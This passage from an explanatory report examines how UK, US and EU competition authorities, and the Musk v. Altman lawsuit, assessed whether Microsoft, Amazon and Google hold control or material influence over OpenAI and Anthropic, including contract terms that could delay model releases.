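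Two months later the CMA did decide the question for Google, and found that it had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat. It had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar ones and might want different things from Anthropic. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests.

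The CMA also noted that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. This supports the argument that a lab with several suppliers is harder to pressure. But the finding about Google doesn't show that Amazon also lacked influence, because Anthropic relied on Amazon as its main cloud provider. Both decisions also predate most of the money that the two companies have committed to Anthropic.

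### Why "no merger" does not mean autonomy

| Partnership | Date of decision | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Did Microsoft have material influence? | No |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Did Amazon have material influence? | Undecided, because the UK size tests were not met |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Did Google have material influence? | No |
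| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Had Microsoft gained de facto control? | No, but it had a high degree of material influence |

In all four cases, the CMA decided that it could not review the partnership. Readers therefore cannot tell from a headline that the CMA "cleared" a deal whether the investor had a lot of influence over the lab or hardly any.

A licensee can also completely take away one of the lab's five release decisions without controlling the lab. For example, if a licensee could veto any publication of weights but had no say over the lab's research, products or prices, it would not determine the lab's policy as a whole, so the CMA would probably find material influence at most.

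The CMA was looking for harm to competition, such as Microsoft keeping OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers. It had no reason to examine whether OpenAI could make Microsoft withdraw a dangerous model, which matters more for safety. Joel Bamford, who signed the decision for the CMA, warned that it was about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

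The CMA's OpenAI decision is still some of the best public evidence about the partnership, because the CMA saw confidential documents from both companies. It counts against Musk's claim that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI, because OpenAI pursued Microsoft's customers, which a captured company would be very unlikely to do. It also counts against the idea that OpenAI made its commercial decisions alone.

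The legal test may become narrower. In January 2026 the British government proposed replacing the CMA's open-ended list of criteria for material influence with a closed one, according to the law firm Linklaters. The proposed criteria include commercial and financial arrangements and access to confidential strategic information. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, argued that the CMA would still have had grounds for its AI inquiries under this test. The consultation closed on 31 March 2026, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted.

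### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to answer questions about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff did not apply a legal test of control or assess whether anyone had broken the law. Because they had to protect trade secrets, they often reported that "at least one" partnership contained a particular term, but did not name the companies.

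At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. The staff found that companies differed in how much they had used these rights.

The staff also noted that, even without its observer seat on OpenAI's board, Microsoft would continue to receive information and attend regular meetings with other stakeholders. They added that one person had sat on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years. This was the investor Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director, so Hoffman was not its appointee. He still had duties to both companies, which could be awkward if OpenAI's board discussed a release that would hurt Microsoft.

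The most important finding for release decisions was about parity, a lab's promise to treat its partner's cloud at least as well as its own service. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud. It also could not attract customers to its own API by offering substantially better models there.

A parity term that requires simultaneous availability can delay a launch without giving anyone a veto. If a lab has a model ready on 1 March and its partner needs until 22 March to prepare, the lab's own customers must wait three weeks. Unless the contract sets a deadline, a partner that dislikes a release can delay it by preparing slowly. One cloud company described simultaneous availability as its "core ask" in an internal document. It had also sought parity on features, prices and marketing.

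More than one partnership limited the lab's ability to share certain benefits with competing clouds. FTC staff warned that exclusivity and large spending commitments could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers. That would leave the lab more exposed to the hold-up problem.

The study also reports that one company described embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property, and that at least one cloud company could see customer numbers for the lab's own API. With such information, a licensee can judge whether a release would threaten its sales before the lab announces it.

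All five FTC commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, though two dissented in part, according to the agency's announcement. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) judged in August that the report's significance remained uncertain under the Trump administration. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have imposed the firmest official limits on OpenAI so far, using their powers over charities to secure the conditions on its restructuring.

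The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment under EU merger rules. Those rules require "decisive influence", a higher threshold than Britain's "material influence". Fortune (2024) reported that by May the Commission saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. In February 2024, the French competition authority began a study of generative AI that included the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

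### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit raised the question of Microsoft's role differently. He filed the federal case in August 2024 and accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early days, according to the Daily Journal, and said the money was for a non-profit that would benefit humanity.

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach through its $13 billion in investments. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he asked the court to undo OpenAI's reorganisation, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion.

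The CMA's decision broadly supports the distinction Nadella drew in court between having rights to OpenAI's technology and controlling the company. But the distinction leaves out material influence, which Microsoft had acknowledged to the CMA.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two years to bring the enrichment claim, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’*. OpenAI had discussed becoming a for-profit company in 2017 and created its for-profit arm in 2019.

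The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, 2026). Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The German broadcaster DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Accounts differ on how the claim against Microsoft failed. eWeek reports that the jury rejected it because it was also filed too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* says the jury never reached it because the claims against OpenAI had already failed. Neither account suggests that the jury decided what Microsoft had done or whether it controlled OpenAI.

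The CMA and Musk both ran into time limits because the partnership's basic terms dated from 2019. OpenAI had no commercial product then, so few people outside the two companies could have known how much those terms would matter. Authorities and donors who wait until a lab succeeds may no longer be able to challenge the deal that shaped it.

A verdict for Musk would not have settled the question of control either. To win his claim of aiding and abetting, he had to show that Microsoft knew of a breach and gave substantial help. A bank that knowingly helps a trustee misuse a charity's money can be liable even if the trustee makes every decision. The jury could have found that Microsoft helped OpenAI abandon its mission while OpenAI's leaders remained free to choose what to release. It could also have cleared Microsoft of aiding any breach even if Microsoft's contracts gave it a veto over OpenAI's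 models.
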